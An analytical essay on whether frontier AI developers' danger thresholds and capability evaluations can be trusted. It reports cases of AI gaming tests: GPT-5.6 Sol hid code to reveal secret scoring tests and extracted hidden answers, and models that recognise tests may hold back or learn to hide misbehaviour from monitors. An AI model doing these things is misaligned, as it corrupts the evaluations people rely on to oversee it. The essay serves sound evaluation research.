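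Version 3.4 addressed a case in which AI prevents a slowdown. Suppose effective compute has been growing ninefold a year and would have slowed to threefold a year without AI, but AI keeps it growing ninefold. Without AI, ninefold growth would have taken two years instead of one, so AI has doubled the pace compared with what would have happened. Anthropic decided that this does not count, because the overall pace is no faster than before. It added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

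In version 3.0, a model crossed the novel-weapons threshold by significantly helping a team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since version 3.3, in May 2026, damage comparable to COVID-19 is enough, which makes the threshold easier to cross. But the model must now replace scarce experts across the whole task, which probably makes it harder to cross. The later wording is clearer, though it is difficult to say whether it is stricter overall.

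### Learning, or moving the line

The charitable explanation is that Anthropic learned from using its thresholds. It wrote the first ones before anyone had applied such a policy, and several of the changes fix ambiguities that readers had found. Anthropic also lowered the level of harm required to meet the novel weapons threshold and added new thresholds, which a company that only wanted to avoid crossing its thresholds would be unlikely to do.

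The less charitable account is that the thresholds change when they become inconvenient. The best evidence is the timing in February 2026. On 10 February, Anthropic warned that it was getting harder to rule out a crossing of the threshold for automating entry-level research. Version 3.0 took effect two weeks later without that threshold.

This also has an innocent explanation. If a model crossed the old threshold, Anthropic had to show how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. The company had already promised to report on that risk for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. The new version also has a threshold specifically for sabotage. Anthropic therefore dropped a threshold it could no longer apply with confidence but kept much of the protection attached to it.

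A developer can also keep a threshold unchanged but weaken its commitments about what happens once a model crosses it. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that, under version 3.0, the company would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. Anthropic argues that if a careful company pauses alone, careless ones may set the pace. Zvi's two-part commentary, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that people had relied on the earlier promises. The second part adds that the policy's central principle is trust, because Anthropic can change the policy at any time.

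In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met the research threshold, based on what it expects from future models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The declaration is evidence against the theory that the company will always move a threshold before reaching it. But it is weaker evidence than it would have been under the old policy, when crossing the threshold could have obliged Anthropic to stop.

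OpenAI's record is also mixed. Its first framework had a Critical level for persuasion, which Zvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes as the power to convince "almost anyone" to act on a harmful belief. In 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved persuasion out of the framework and into other policies, such as restrictions on political campaigning. OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm, but Zvi found this unconvincing.

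Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August 2026, after Astra came near the Critical cyber threshold. On 1 September the company declared the threshold crossed, although a suspicious observer would have expected the threshold to be moved during the rewrite.

The direction of the changes alone can't show whether a company revised its thresholds because it learned more or because it wanted to avoid crossing them. If developers deliberately set their first thresholds low to be safe, both motives would mostly raise them. A useful record would show what the company knew when it made each change. For every revision, it would give the old and new wording, the verdict on every current model under each, the reason for the change, the date someone first proposed it, and the test results the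 company had by then. An outside body could hold the sensitive parts and confirm the dates.

If a company revises its thresholds because it has learned more, most revisions should leave the verdicts on existing models unchanged, or the company should have proposed them before the relevant results came in. A company that was changing thresholds to accommodate its models would repeatedly make revisions that put a model comfortably below the new threshold after it had crossed the old one or could no longer be shown to be below it.

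Anthropic already keeps a similar record for its safety goals in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, which lists each former goal with its original wording, target date and outcome. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method of finding ways around its weapons filters that would match all the outsiders in its reward programme. The target date was January 2027, and Anthropic recorded the goal as complete on 6 October. Anthropic also keeps a changelog for its thresholds that gives reasons for changes, but it doesn't include the verdict on each model under the wording being replaced.

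## Showing that a model is below a threshold

Even when a threshold is precisely worded, a developer can only argue indirectly that its model has not reached it. In the banknote company's case, one plumber who prints passable notes with the model's help, and couldn't have done so alone, is enough to show that the model can coach a forger. But if every plumber tested fails, that doesn't show that the model can't, because the next one might succeed, or an earlier one might have succeeded with a better prompt.

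### What a pass and a fail can show

The usual argument that a model is below a threshold relies on a proxy test of an easier step, such as telling a beginner which paper to buy. A model that fails the test is below the threshold, but one that passes may or may not have reached it.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies two premises behind many safety arguments of this kind. One is that a model that doesn't show an ability in tests probably can't cause harm with it. The other is that testers will see simpler abilities before dangerous ones emerge. If the second premise is false, a model could go from failing the easy tests to having the dangerous ability between two rounds of testing.

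Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how a test loses its value in this argument. Suppose the company initially thinks there is a 10% chance that its model can coach a forger. A model with this ability would pass the paper test 95% of the time, with the other 5% allowing for careless testing. When the test is new, only 20% of models without the ability pass it, but two years later 90% do.

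| Chance that the model can coach a forger | After a fail | After a pass |
|---|---|---|
| New test | 0.7% | 35% |
| Same test two years later | 5.3% | 10.5% |

A pass on the old test raises the company's estimate only from 10% to 10.5%. Testing more steps doesn't help once models pass all of them. The company then has no failure to show that the model is below the threshold, and it can't conclude that the model has reached the threshold either, because the model may be unable to put the steps together.

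Some tests have two cutoff scores for this reason. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the report published with the model, describes a long virology exercise. A score below 50% rules out the ability that requires stronger safeguards, a score above 80% rules it in, and a score in between calls for more evaluation. The upper cutoff is harder to justify because it assumes that the exercise covers most of what the dangerous task requires. For another test, on unusual biological knowledge, Anthropic expected models that did badly to be unable to help invent new weapons, but it didn't know what score should count as a pass.

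### Fifty failures in fifty attempts

Where testers can safely let a model try the whole task, they can count its successes. Suppose a model makes 50 independent attempts and fails every time. If its true chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)^50. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

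The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 6%. After n straight failures, this limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 straight failures and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. A single success in the 50 attempts would raise the limit to about 9%.

Whether 6% is low enough depends on the danger. At a success rate of 5.8%, someone who tries 12 times has a roughly even chance of succeeding at least once. In the earlier calculation, a government that would accept 10 extra deaths a year could accept an uplift of only one success in 50,000 attempts. Showing that a success rate was that low would take about 150,000 failures in a row.

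The 6% limit also assumes that the attempts resemble real use, that the model makes a full effort and that the test task represents the dangerous one. The formula accounts only for chance, so it gives the same low limit even if one of these assumptions is false.

Real users may have more time or money than the testers allowed. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, has a practice computer network called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to break through. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. Fifty failures at 10 million tokens would have supported the 6% limit only for attempts of that size, not for an attacker who paid for 30 million.

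If a model doesn't make a full effort, its failed attempts don't measure its ability. For instance, a model may refuse a dangerous request, but someone who stole its weights could train it to stop refusing.

A task may be unrepresentative because it is harder than the real one, or because it is broken. The attempts may also not be independent. If the 50 attempts are five tries at each of ten tasks, and a model that fails a task once will always fail it, the testers have only ten independent results, and the upper limit is 26%.

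*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, found an extreme case of a broken test in SecEval, a quiz on which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. The quiz software allowed five tokens for each answer, but the service that ran the model rejected any limit below 16, so every request failed. The 0.3% came from letters in the error messages that happened to match the right answers. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%. Most testers would notice a score of 0.3%, since random guessing would do better, but they might miss a fault that lowered a model's score by 20 points.

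### How far weak elicitation can understate a model

The token budget alone can change the result. On its short hacking exercises, AISI estimates the 80% time horizon of the best current models at roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. A tester who stopped at the smaller budget would therefore understate the horizon about sevenfold.

An attacker could easily afford the larger budget. According to AISI, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens costs around $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Testers spend much more in total because they have to run many tasks several times each.

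To see how widely this applies, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks in coding, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). They allowed each attempt 5 to 30 million tokens, ten to a thousand times the usual budget. The models could summarise their earlier work when their context window was full, and could submit up to 999 answers. After each submission, the models learned whether the answer was right in one version of the experiment, and only that it had been saved in the other.

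Scores on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and a set of command-line tasks kept rising well past the usual token budgets, and newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets than older ones. Repeated submissions helped on every benchmark, but extra tokens didn't. On HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. This suggests the gap between scores at usual and large budgets may be smaller in laboratory biology than in hacking, although the sources include no measurements of it in biology.

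A developer who wants an upper limit on a model's ability therefore needs a curve that has stopped rising. If scores are still rising when the budget runs out, the last score is only a lower limit. Even a flat curve may reflect a time limit or poor tools, and McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods that a determined user could improve on.

Outside testers are less likely to find a model's best performance. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outside testers can often only send the model questions and read its answers. They can't retrain it or examine its internal workings, either of which might reveal an ability that ordinary prompts miss.

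A commenter on the LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* guesses that the gap has shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because developers now use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. This should bring out most of the ability that is easy to reach. But this argument applies to budgets like those used in training, so it is compatible with AISI's finding that much larger budgets reveal more ability.

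### Setting a safety margin

A developer can allow for weak elicitation by requiring the measured result to be well below the threshold. If better elicitation could multiply the measured level s by a factor g, the developer should report "not reached" only when

s × g < t

Suppose the threshold t is an 80% horizon of 40 hours. If a model's measured horizon is two hours, then with a sevenfold allowance its true horizon could be as high as 14 hours, which is still below the threshold. But the margin also has to last until the next round of tests. If horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimates for its own tasks, the best models will go from 14 hours to 40 in about five and a half months, so a developer that tests once a year would need a bigger margin.

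The weak point is g, because testers can measure only the gains from techniques they already have. Anthropic dropped its fixed sixfold buffer in 2024 for a similar reason, and the Opus 4.6 system card uses other kinds of margin. The company took the best score from any version of the model saved during training, including versions not trained to refuse harmful requests. It deliberately set some pass marks low. It also asked staff to consider what the model could do after three months of improvements to its scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work.

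One result in the card shows how much a scaffold can matter. The task was to speed up a kernel, a small program that does the heavy calculations on a chip. Anthropic estimated that a 200-fold speed-up represented about eight hours of expert work and a 300-fold speed-up about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 achieved 190-fold with the standard scaffold, just under the eight-hour mark, and 427-fold with an experimental one, well over the 40-hour mark.

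The LessWrong commenter suggests setting the margin more cautiously, by assuming that a model could do as well on messy real tasks as on the kind of task it practised in training. In Naam's comparison, that would mean using the nine hours extrapolated from METR's chart instead of the 16 minutes he estimated for real requests at OpenAI. This may overstate the danger considerably, but a safety margin is supposed to err in that direction.

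### When models recognise a test

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In a February 2026 progress report, METR called this a significant challenge for tests of how models tend to behave, and warned that capable models might also hold back on other tests. In June, METR (2026) observed "substantial situational awareness" in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment, but did not publish how often it saw either.

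Even a measured rate of test awareness would be hard to interpret. Testers usually detect awareness by reading a model's written reasoning, so they miss any that the model doesn't write down. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, his commentary on the system card, Zvi expects models to mention it less as recognising a test becomes automatic. Recognising a test also doesn't mean that a model holds back in it. Awareness could make the model try harder, as students usually do in exams.

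To rule out a capability, testers need to know how often the model holds back. Suppose again that a model fails 50 times out of 50. The test record would look the same however many of those failures were deliberate. If the model held back in half of the attempts, the testers have only 25 real failures, and the upper limit on its success rate rises from 6% to 11%. If it held back in 45, they have five real failures and the limit is 45%. If it held back every time, the test sets no upper limit.

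Anthropic tried to measure how awareness of being tested affects Opus 4.6's behaviour by suppressing the model's internal representations of being in a test. According to the summary that Zvi quotes, this modestly increased some kinds of bad behaviour, particularly going along with harmful instructions, and had limited effects on other evaluations. Zvi agreed that awareness wasn't distorting the results much "yet". This is mildly reassuring, though the experiment could miss the effects of any awareness that the method failed to suppress.

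Testers can also look for signs of deliberate failure in the model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using an AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. This method depends on the reasoning fairly reflecting what the model is doing. METR welcomed OpenAI's practice of not training models against their written reasoning because such training could teach them to hide their intentions.

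METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible misbehaviour partly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. If future models show much less misbehaviour, METR could become more worried, because the models may have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks outsiders would need deep access to the developer's systems to tell whether a model is behaving better or hiding its misbehaviour.

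### Cheating and the three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can distort a score in either direction. METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests METR would use for scoring. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

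METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Counting the attempts as failures assumes the model couldn't have done the tasks honestly, and nobody knows whether that's true. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do and gives a result far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

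Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares this to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 when you wear boots. The comparison is apt, but cheating also takes skill. If a model "fails" a test because it found and exploited a flaw in the testing software, the result offers little reassurance to someone worried about computer break-ins.

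METR still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress, which together suggested that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. This is a reasonable way to estimate an ordinary model's ability, but a poor way to detect a sudden jump, because it assumes that the trend continues. METR disclosed that OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. It said that the review hadn't changed its conclusions, but that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

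### Claude Opus 4.6 and the staff survey

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its policy still had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic had built two sets of automated tests to rule this out.

One set consisted of small research projects like those Anthropic's own researchers had worked on. Anthropic reasoned that a model that couldn't do most of them wouldn't meet the company's expectations of a new researcher. It set a cautious mark of 0.6, so that it could be confident a model scoring below that hadn't reached the threshold. Opus 4.6 scored 0.612, and its predecessor had scored 0.604.

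In the other set, models had to improve machine-learning code or build software. Opus 4.6 reached most of the marks, often easily. It sped up the training of a small language model 34-fold, when the mark was fourfold. But it failed the hard version of a forecasting task, and its compiler for an unfamiliar programming language passed only 66% of the complex tests, when the mark was 90%. These failures would show that the model is below the threshold if every entry-level researcher could do the same tasks. However, Anthropic estimated that the compiler mark represented 40 hours of human work, and a competent new researcher might miss it too. The company judged the tests saturated or nearly so and decided to stop using them.

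Zvi argued on LessWrong that when a model passes every test for some property, the developer should either presume that the model has the property or admit to needing better tests. Anthropic's tests were meant only to rule out the ability to replace a researcher, so the company didn't have to presume that the model had this ability when it passed. But Anthropic still needed other evidence, and it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff.

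Anthropic asked 16 people whether better scaffolding and tools could, within three months, turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had answered "likely" or "already". It reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection, and it summarised the result as none out of 16.

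There is a good case for asking staff. The threshold describes a job they know, and they had used the model. Anthropic argued that looking at real effects on its research could be more accurate than giving models a fixed set of tasks. It also included staff who weren't heavy users, because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. The respondents gave specific reasons, saying that the model had trouble revising its plans, lost track of context in large codebases and couldn't manage a week-long task with the usual ambiguities. Following up also made some sense, because several of the five had contradicted themselves, for example by doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with help.

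The survey was still weak evidence for ruling the threshold out. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic would have reported the same result of none out of 16. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people write in a number.

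METR also learned that one of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up, so the accurate result was 15 out of 16. Anthropic followed up only with the five who had given worrying answers. Some of the other 11 may also have misread the question, but they had no chance to change their answers. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the follow-ups, though it had only summaries of them. If the 16 were a random sample, the original five worrying answers would be consistent with anything from about 11% to 59% of the technical staff giving such an answer.

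Another objection is that the respondents had an interest in the answer, because they worked for the company that wanted to release the model. Zvi summed up his reaction to the reliance on employees as "Yikes". The survey also opened with a statement that it was a main input to the decision on the threshold, and METR thought this framing might nudge respondents towards ruling out that the model had reached it.

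The pressure to say no was probably smaller than it looks. A "yes" would have meant little extra work for Anthropic, which already had the level of security required for crossing the threshold and had promised the required risk report whatever the verdict. A "yes" might still have embarrassed the company or alarmed regulators, and an outsider can't measure how much such worries influenced the 16 people.

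People can also misjudge AI's usefulness without any conflict of interest. In a METR trial with tools from early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. If Anthropic's staff also overrated the model, their "no" would be more reliable than it looks. But the trial involved different people and much older tools, so it is stronger evidence that such judgments are unreliable than that Anthropic's staff overrated the model.

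Anthropic also cited its review of internal use, which is better suited than the survey to showing that Opus 4.6 is below the threshold. The review found many real research tasks that the model had failed but that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. Such failures count directly against the claim that the model could replace that researcher. However, the system card describes them only as "a significant number", so readers can't judge how common or how basic they were.

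METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it relied on its own test results and on months of public use that had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research, rather than on Anthropic's published case. The evidence from public use did not exist when the model was released. The staff survey would probably have detected a model far above the threshold, because most of the staff would have noticed that it could do a colleague's job, but the survey couldn't distinguish a model just below the threshold from one just above it.

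### The prediction that inability arguments would fail

In early 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Transformer that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". He meant arguments that a model is safe because it can't do the dangerous thing.

A year later, the prediction was about half right. As Shlegeris would have expected, Anthropic could no longer use its automated tests to argue that Opus 4.6 could not replace a researcher. But Anthropic still made the claim, using staff opinion to support it instead. In biology, the company had already adopted stronger safeguards as a precaution, without having established that its model needed them.

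Developers were still making inability arguments well after the year was up. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treated all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but stated that none reached High in AI self-improvement. By then, OpenAI was making the argument in only one of the three areas. In September, OpenAI declared its Astra model Critical in cybersecurity, and in November Anthropic declared that its threshold for AI research had been met.

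Transformer expected the arguments to fail because models would be able to do dangerous things. OpenAI's declaration about Astra fits that explanation. But if METR's later judgment is right, Opus 4.6 was probably still below the threshold when the automated tests stopped supporting the argument that it was.

Instead of showing that a new model is below a threshold, some developers now compare it with an older one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, concludes overall that the model doesn't advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. This is much easier to show, because ordinary benchmarks can rank two models even when nobody knows what level of capability is dangerous. But if Anthropic underestimated the more capable model, its assessment of the new one contains the same mistake.

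## Evidence that would tell the two readings apart

To catch a mistake like that, a developer needs to check its tests against an independent standard, as a shopkeeper checks a scale with a one-kilogram weight. No such standard exists for dangerous abilities, because there is no model that everyone agrees can coach a weapon-builder, and nobody can safely find out which models can.

Scientists once had the same problem with temperature. Hasok Chang's history *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how they came to trust thermometers without a true one to compare them with.

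### How thermometers corrected one another

Testers who try to infer a dangerous ability from a quiz score face what Chang calls the problem of nomic measurement. The same problem arises with temperature, which we can't observe directly. We can observe something else, such as the height of a column of mercury, but to infer the temperature from it we need a law that connects the two, and to test that law we would already have to know the temperature.

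The choice of liquid made a big difference. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on the book, compares thermometers that all read 0 °C at the freezing point of water and 100 °C at its boiling point. When the mercury thermometer read 50 °C, the alcohol one read 44 °C and the water one 26 °C. In 1772 Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, tested the liquids by mixing hot and cold water and calculating how warm the mixture should be, and mercury came closest to the calculated temperature. But he had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree, and John Dalton objected in 1808 that nobody had established this.

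In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault used a weaker test. If a type of thermometer gives the true temperature, thermometers of that type must at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made with crystal read 360.5 °C and one made with ordinary glass read 354 °C. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 °C of each other. Granados Mateo points out in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that Regnault had shown the air thermometer to be more consistent than its rivals but had not proved it correct. A thermometer filled with a different gas still differed from it by almost 3 °C at around 320 °C.

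An instrument can also go out of range without anyone noticing. Mercury freezes at about −40 °F, but during an expedition to Siberia between 1733 and 1743, Johann Gmelin recorded −120 °F on a mercury thermometer and took this as proof of extraordinary cold. The mercury had frozen, so the reading showed only that the air was about −40 °F or colder. A perfect score on a saturated benchmark likewise gives only a lower limit on a model's ability.

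In 1837 Claude Pouillet measured mercury's freezing point with two kinds of instrument. According to NYU's notes, he got −40.5 °C with a thermocouple, which measures temperature by the electric current across a junction of two metals, and readings within half a degree of that with six alcohol thermometers. Any of these instruments could have been wrong, but the two kinds work in different ways, so they are unlikely to be wrong by the same amount.

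Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Scientists start with an imperfect standard, use it to build a better one, and use the better one to correct the original. The new standard should agree with the old one wherever both work, and with whatever people already know about the range that only the new one can measure. Likewise, a harder AI test should give similar results to the old test for models the old test could still tell apart.

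This is encouraging for AI testing because it means the first tests don't need to be perfect. But thermometry took more than a century to develop, and mercury froze at the same temperature throughout, whereas AI models change every few months and may have seen the tests in training.

There may also be nothing stable for the tests to converge on. Some philosophers conclude from histories like this one that measurements don't reveal facts independent of our interests. Isaac's *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* argues that successful measurement still gives us limited but true knowledge of certain "fixed points". Mercury's freezing point is a good candidate. The two readings disagree partly about whether the ability to coach a weapon-builder has a comparable fixed point.

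### Kinds of validity

Psychologists have a similar problem measuring intelligence and personality. They ask about a test's validity, or how well its results support the conclusions people draw from them.

Content validity is how fully a test covers the task. The banknote company's quiz covers ink and paper but not how to calm a nervous beginner, so its content validity is poor. Construct validity is how well a test measures the intended ability. If the company wrote its quiz in very difficult English, the scores might mostly reflect reading skill. Criterion validity is how closely the results match a separate measure of the outcome people care about, such as how many beginners print passable vouchers with the model's help. Danger thresholds usually lack such a measure.

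*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Its 29 expert reviewers found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but that 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" are. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

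About half the papers (53.4%) gave some evidence of validity, but the bar was low. A paper counted even if its authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The review's numbers are also approximate. When two reviewers independently coded the same 46 papers, their average agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The sample consisted of conference papers, so the tests that developers build privately for dangerous capabilities may be better or worse.

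### How far a result should change our minds

Suppose we think a model has a 20% chance of being above a danger threshold. We have a test that flags 90% of models above the threshold, but also 60% of those below. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be above the threshold, and the test would flag 180 of them. It would also flag 480 of the 800 below. If the test flags our model, the chance that the model is above the threshold is therefore 180 in 660, or about 27%.

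A better test also flags 90% of the systems above the threshold, but only 10% of those below. It would flag 180 of the 200 and 80 of the 800, so the chance for a flagged model is 180 in 260, or about 69%. In general,

odds after the result = odds before × P(flag | above) / P(flag | below)

The odds that the system is dangerous are 1 to 4 before the test. A positive result multiplies them by 1.5 on the weaker test and by 9 on the better one. The two tests would look equally good if a developer reported only that its test catches 90% of dangerous systems.

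The false alarm rate is therefore crucial, but testers can measure it only on systems they know are below the threshold. If they had ten such systems and the test flagged one, their best estimate would be 10%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.3% to 45%. The chance that a flagged model is above the threshold could then be anywhere from 34% to 99%, even if we were certain that the test flags 90% of models above it.

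The same logic applies to the two readings. Five checks could provide evidence that is more likely under one than under the other.

### Trying the test on known cases

A positive control is a case that the tester knows should give a positive result. For example, a medical laboratory runs an infection test on a sample it knows is infected. The banknote company could give its quiz to retired forgers who have trained apprentices. If those forgers fail, a model's failure is no evidence that it can't coach a forger. The company should also give the quiz to people who clearly can't coach anyone, because a quiz that everybody passes can't show who is able to coach.

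On the "not yet reached" reading, the two groups' scores should be far apart, and the models should score like the people without the ability. On the "no reliable threshold" reading, the groups' scores should overlap, or the company should have trouble deciding who belongs in which group. This comparison would take few resources and teach us a lot, but Bean and colleagues found that only 32.4% of benchmark papers compared models with a human baseline.

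The check can fail because the known cases aren't well understood. Even the boiling point of water needed work before anyone could rely on it. Granados Mateo describes how De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask to drive the air out of some water, which then reached 112.2 °C before it boiled. The people used for comparison may also be a poor sample. Witkin complains that METR's human comparisons come from an "exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers".

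A more basic problem is that people and models have different mixtures of skills. Someone who can answer 200 questions about printing has probably spent years around presses and can explain a jam to a beginner. A model that answers the same questions may only have read about printing. So a quiz can separate capable people from incapable ones very well and still mislead testers about models. The ideal positive control would be a model known to have the dangerous ability, but testers don't have one.

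### Fixing the line and the test in advance

A developer can write down the threshold, the test and the rule for interpreting the result before it tests the model. This prevents it from choosing an interpretation after seeing the result. It also needs to say how many tests it will run, because a developer that runs twenty tests and reports three can get almost any verdict by choosing which three to report.

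If the threshold exists but hasn't been reached yet, the developer should be able to apply its rule to one model after another, and people who see the verdicts should mostly accept them. If no reliable threshold exists, the rule will sooner or later give a verdict that even the developer doesn't believe, and the developer will have to reinterpret the question. Anthropic went back to the five staff members who gave worrying answers about Opus 4.6, which looks more like the second case, though one episode can't establish a pattern.

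Research on programmers shows why it matters what researchers fix in advance. Some studies measure AI's benefit by counting lines of code or submitted changes, and find gains of 14% to 51%. But these counts may rise only because AI writes longer code or people split the same work into more pieces. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by having programmers define each task before finding out whether they could use AI for it.

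A fixed test becomes less informative over time because models may saturate it or see the questions. Keeping a threshold fixed also doesn't correct a bad initial choice.

### Independent evaluators with the same evidence

Another check is to give several teams the same complete record of a model's tests and ask each for a verdict before they talk to each other. This applies Regnault's requirement to people. If the "not yet reached" reading is right, the teams should mostly agree, at least about models well below the threshold. If their verdicts vary as widely for those models as for borderline ones, either the threshold or the evidence is inadequate.

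Evaluators can disagree about what even a simple number implies. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) used this figure in standard economic models and concluded that, if the code was as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He adds that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

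Agreement among evaluators is weaker evidence than it looks if they share a mistake. Thermometers made from the same batch of glass would agree with each other but could all be wrong. Teams that trained at the same few organisations and use the same tests may also share mistakes, so a developer should include some people who normally use other methods.

### Agreement between unlike measures

Pouillet's result was convincing because his instruments had different weaknesses. A comparable set of methods for AI might be a quiz, a practical exercise, a trial with beginners and records of real use. If the "not yet reached" reading is right, these methods should all put a model on the same side of the threshold, whereas under the "no reliable threshold" reading the verdict should depend on which method the developer chooses.

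Combining measures can give stronger evidence than using one. If four independent tests each multiply the odds by 1.5 when they flag a model, and all four flag it, a 20% chance rises to about 56%. But if all four are multiple-choice quizzes with the same flaw, they may provide little more evidence than one.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* to see whether benchmarks with the same stated subject ranked the models alike. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a format, such as multiple choice, agreed better than those that shared a subject. BBQ-accuracy, a supposed test of bias, produced rankings closer to those of reasoning tests than to those of other bias tests. Few benchmarks, if any, have been validated, so the researchers could compare them only with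 each other.

Rankings from different capability benchmarks often agreed as well across subjects, such as knowledge and reasoning, as within one. Strong models tend to do well at everything, so this agreement doesn't show that any of the tests measures the ability in question. For a danger threshold, the tests also have to agree on where the line is, not just on which model is better.

Two tests of "reasoning" may also agree only weakly because each validly measures a different kind of reasoning. The study used single questions with no follow-up, so it provides no direct evidence about long practical tests of dangerous abilities.

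### Uplift studies and why they arrive late

Uplift studies come closest to criterion evidence for a danger threshold because they measure the outcome itself, or at least a harmless version of it. The best-documented examples come from programming, where a participant's success poses no danger.

In the trial by Becker and colleagues, 16 experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use it. The researchers calculated

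change in time = average time with AI allowed / average time without − 1

In this trial, programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), although they believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten programmers from the earlier trial, and 4% less for the new recruits. Both confidence intervals included a slowdown of 9%. METR considered the results unreliable, mainly because people had become reluctant to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

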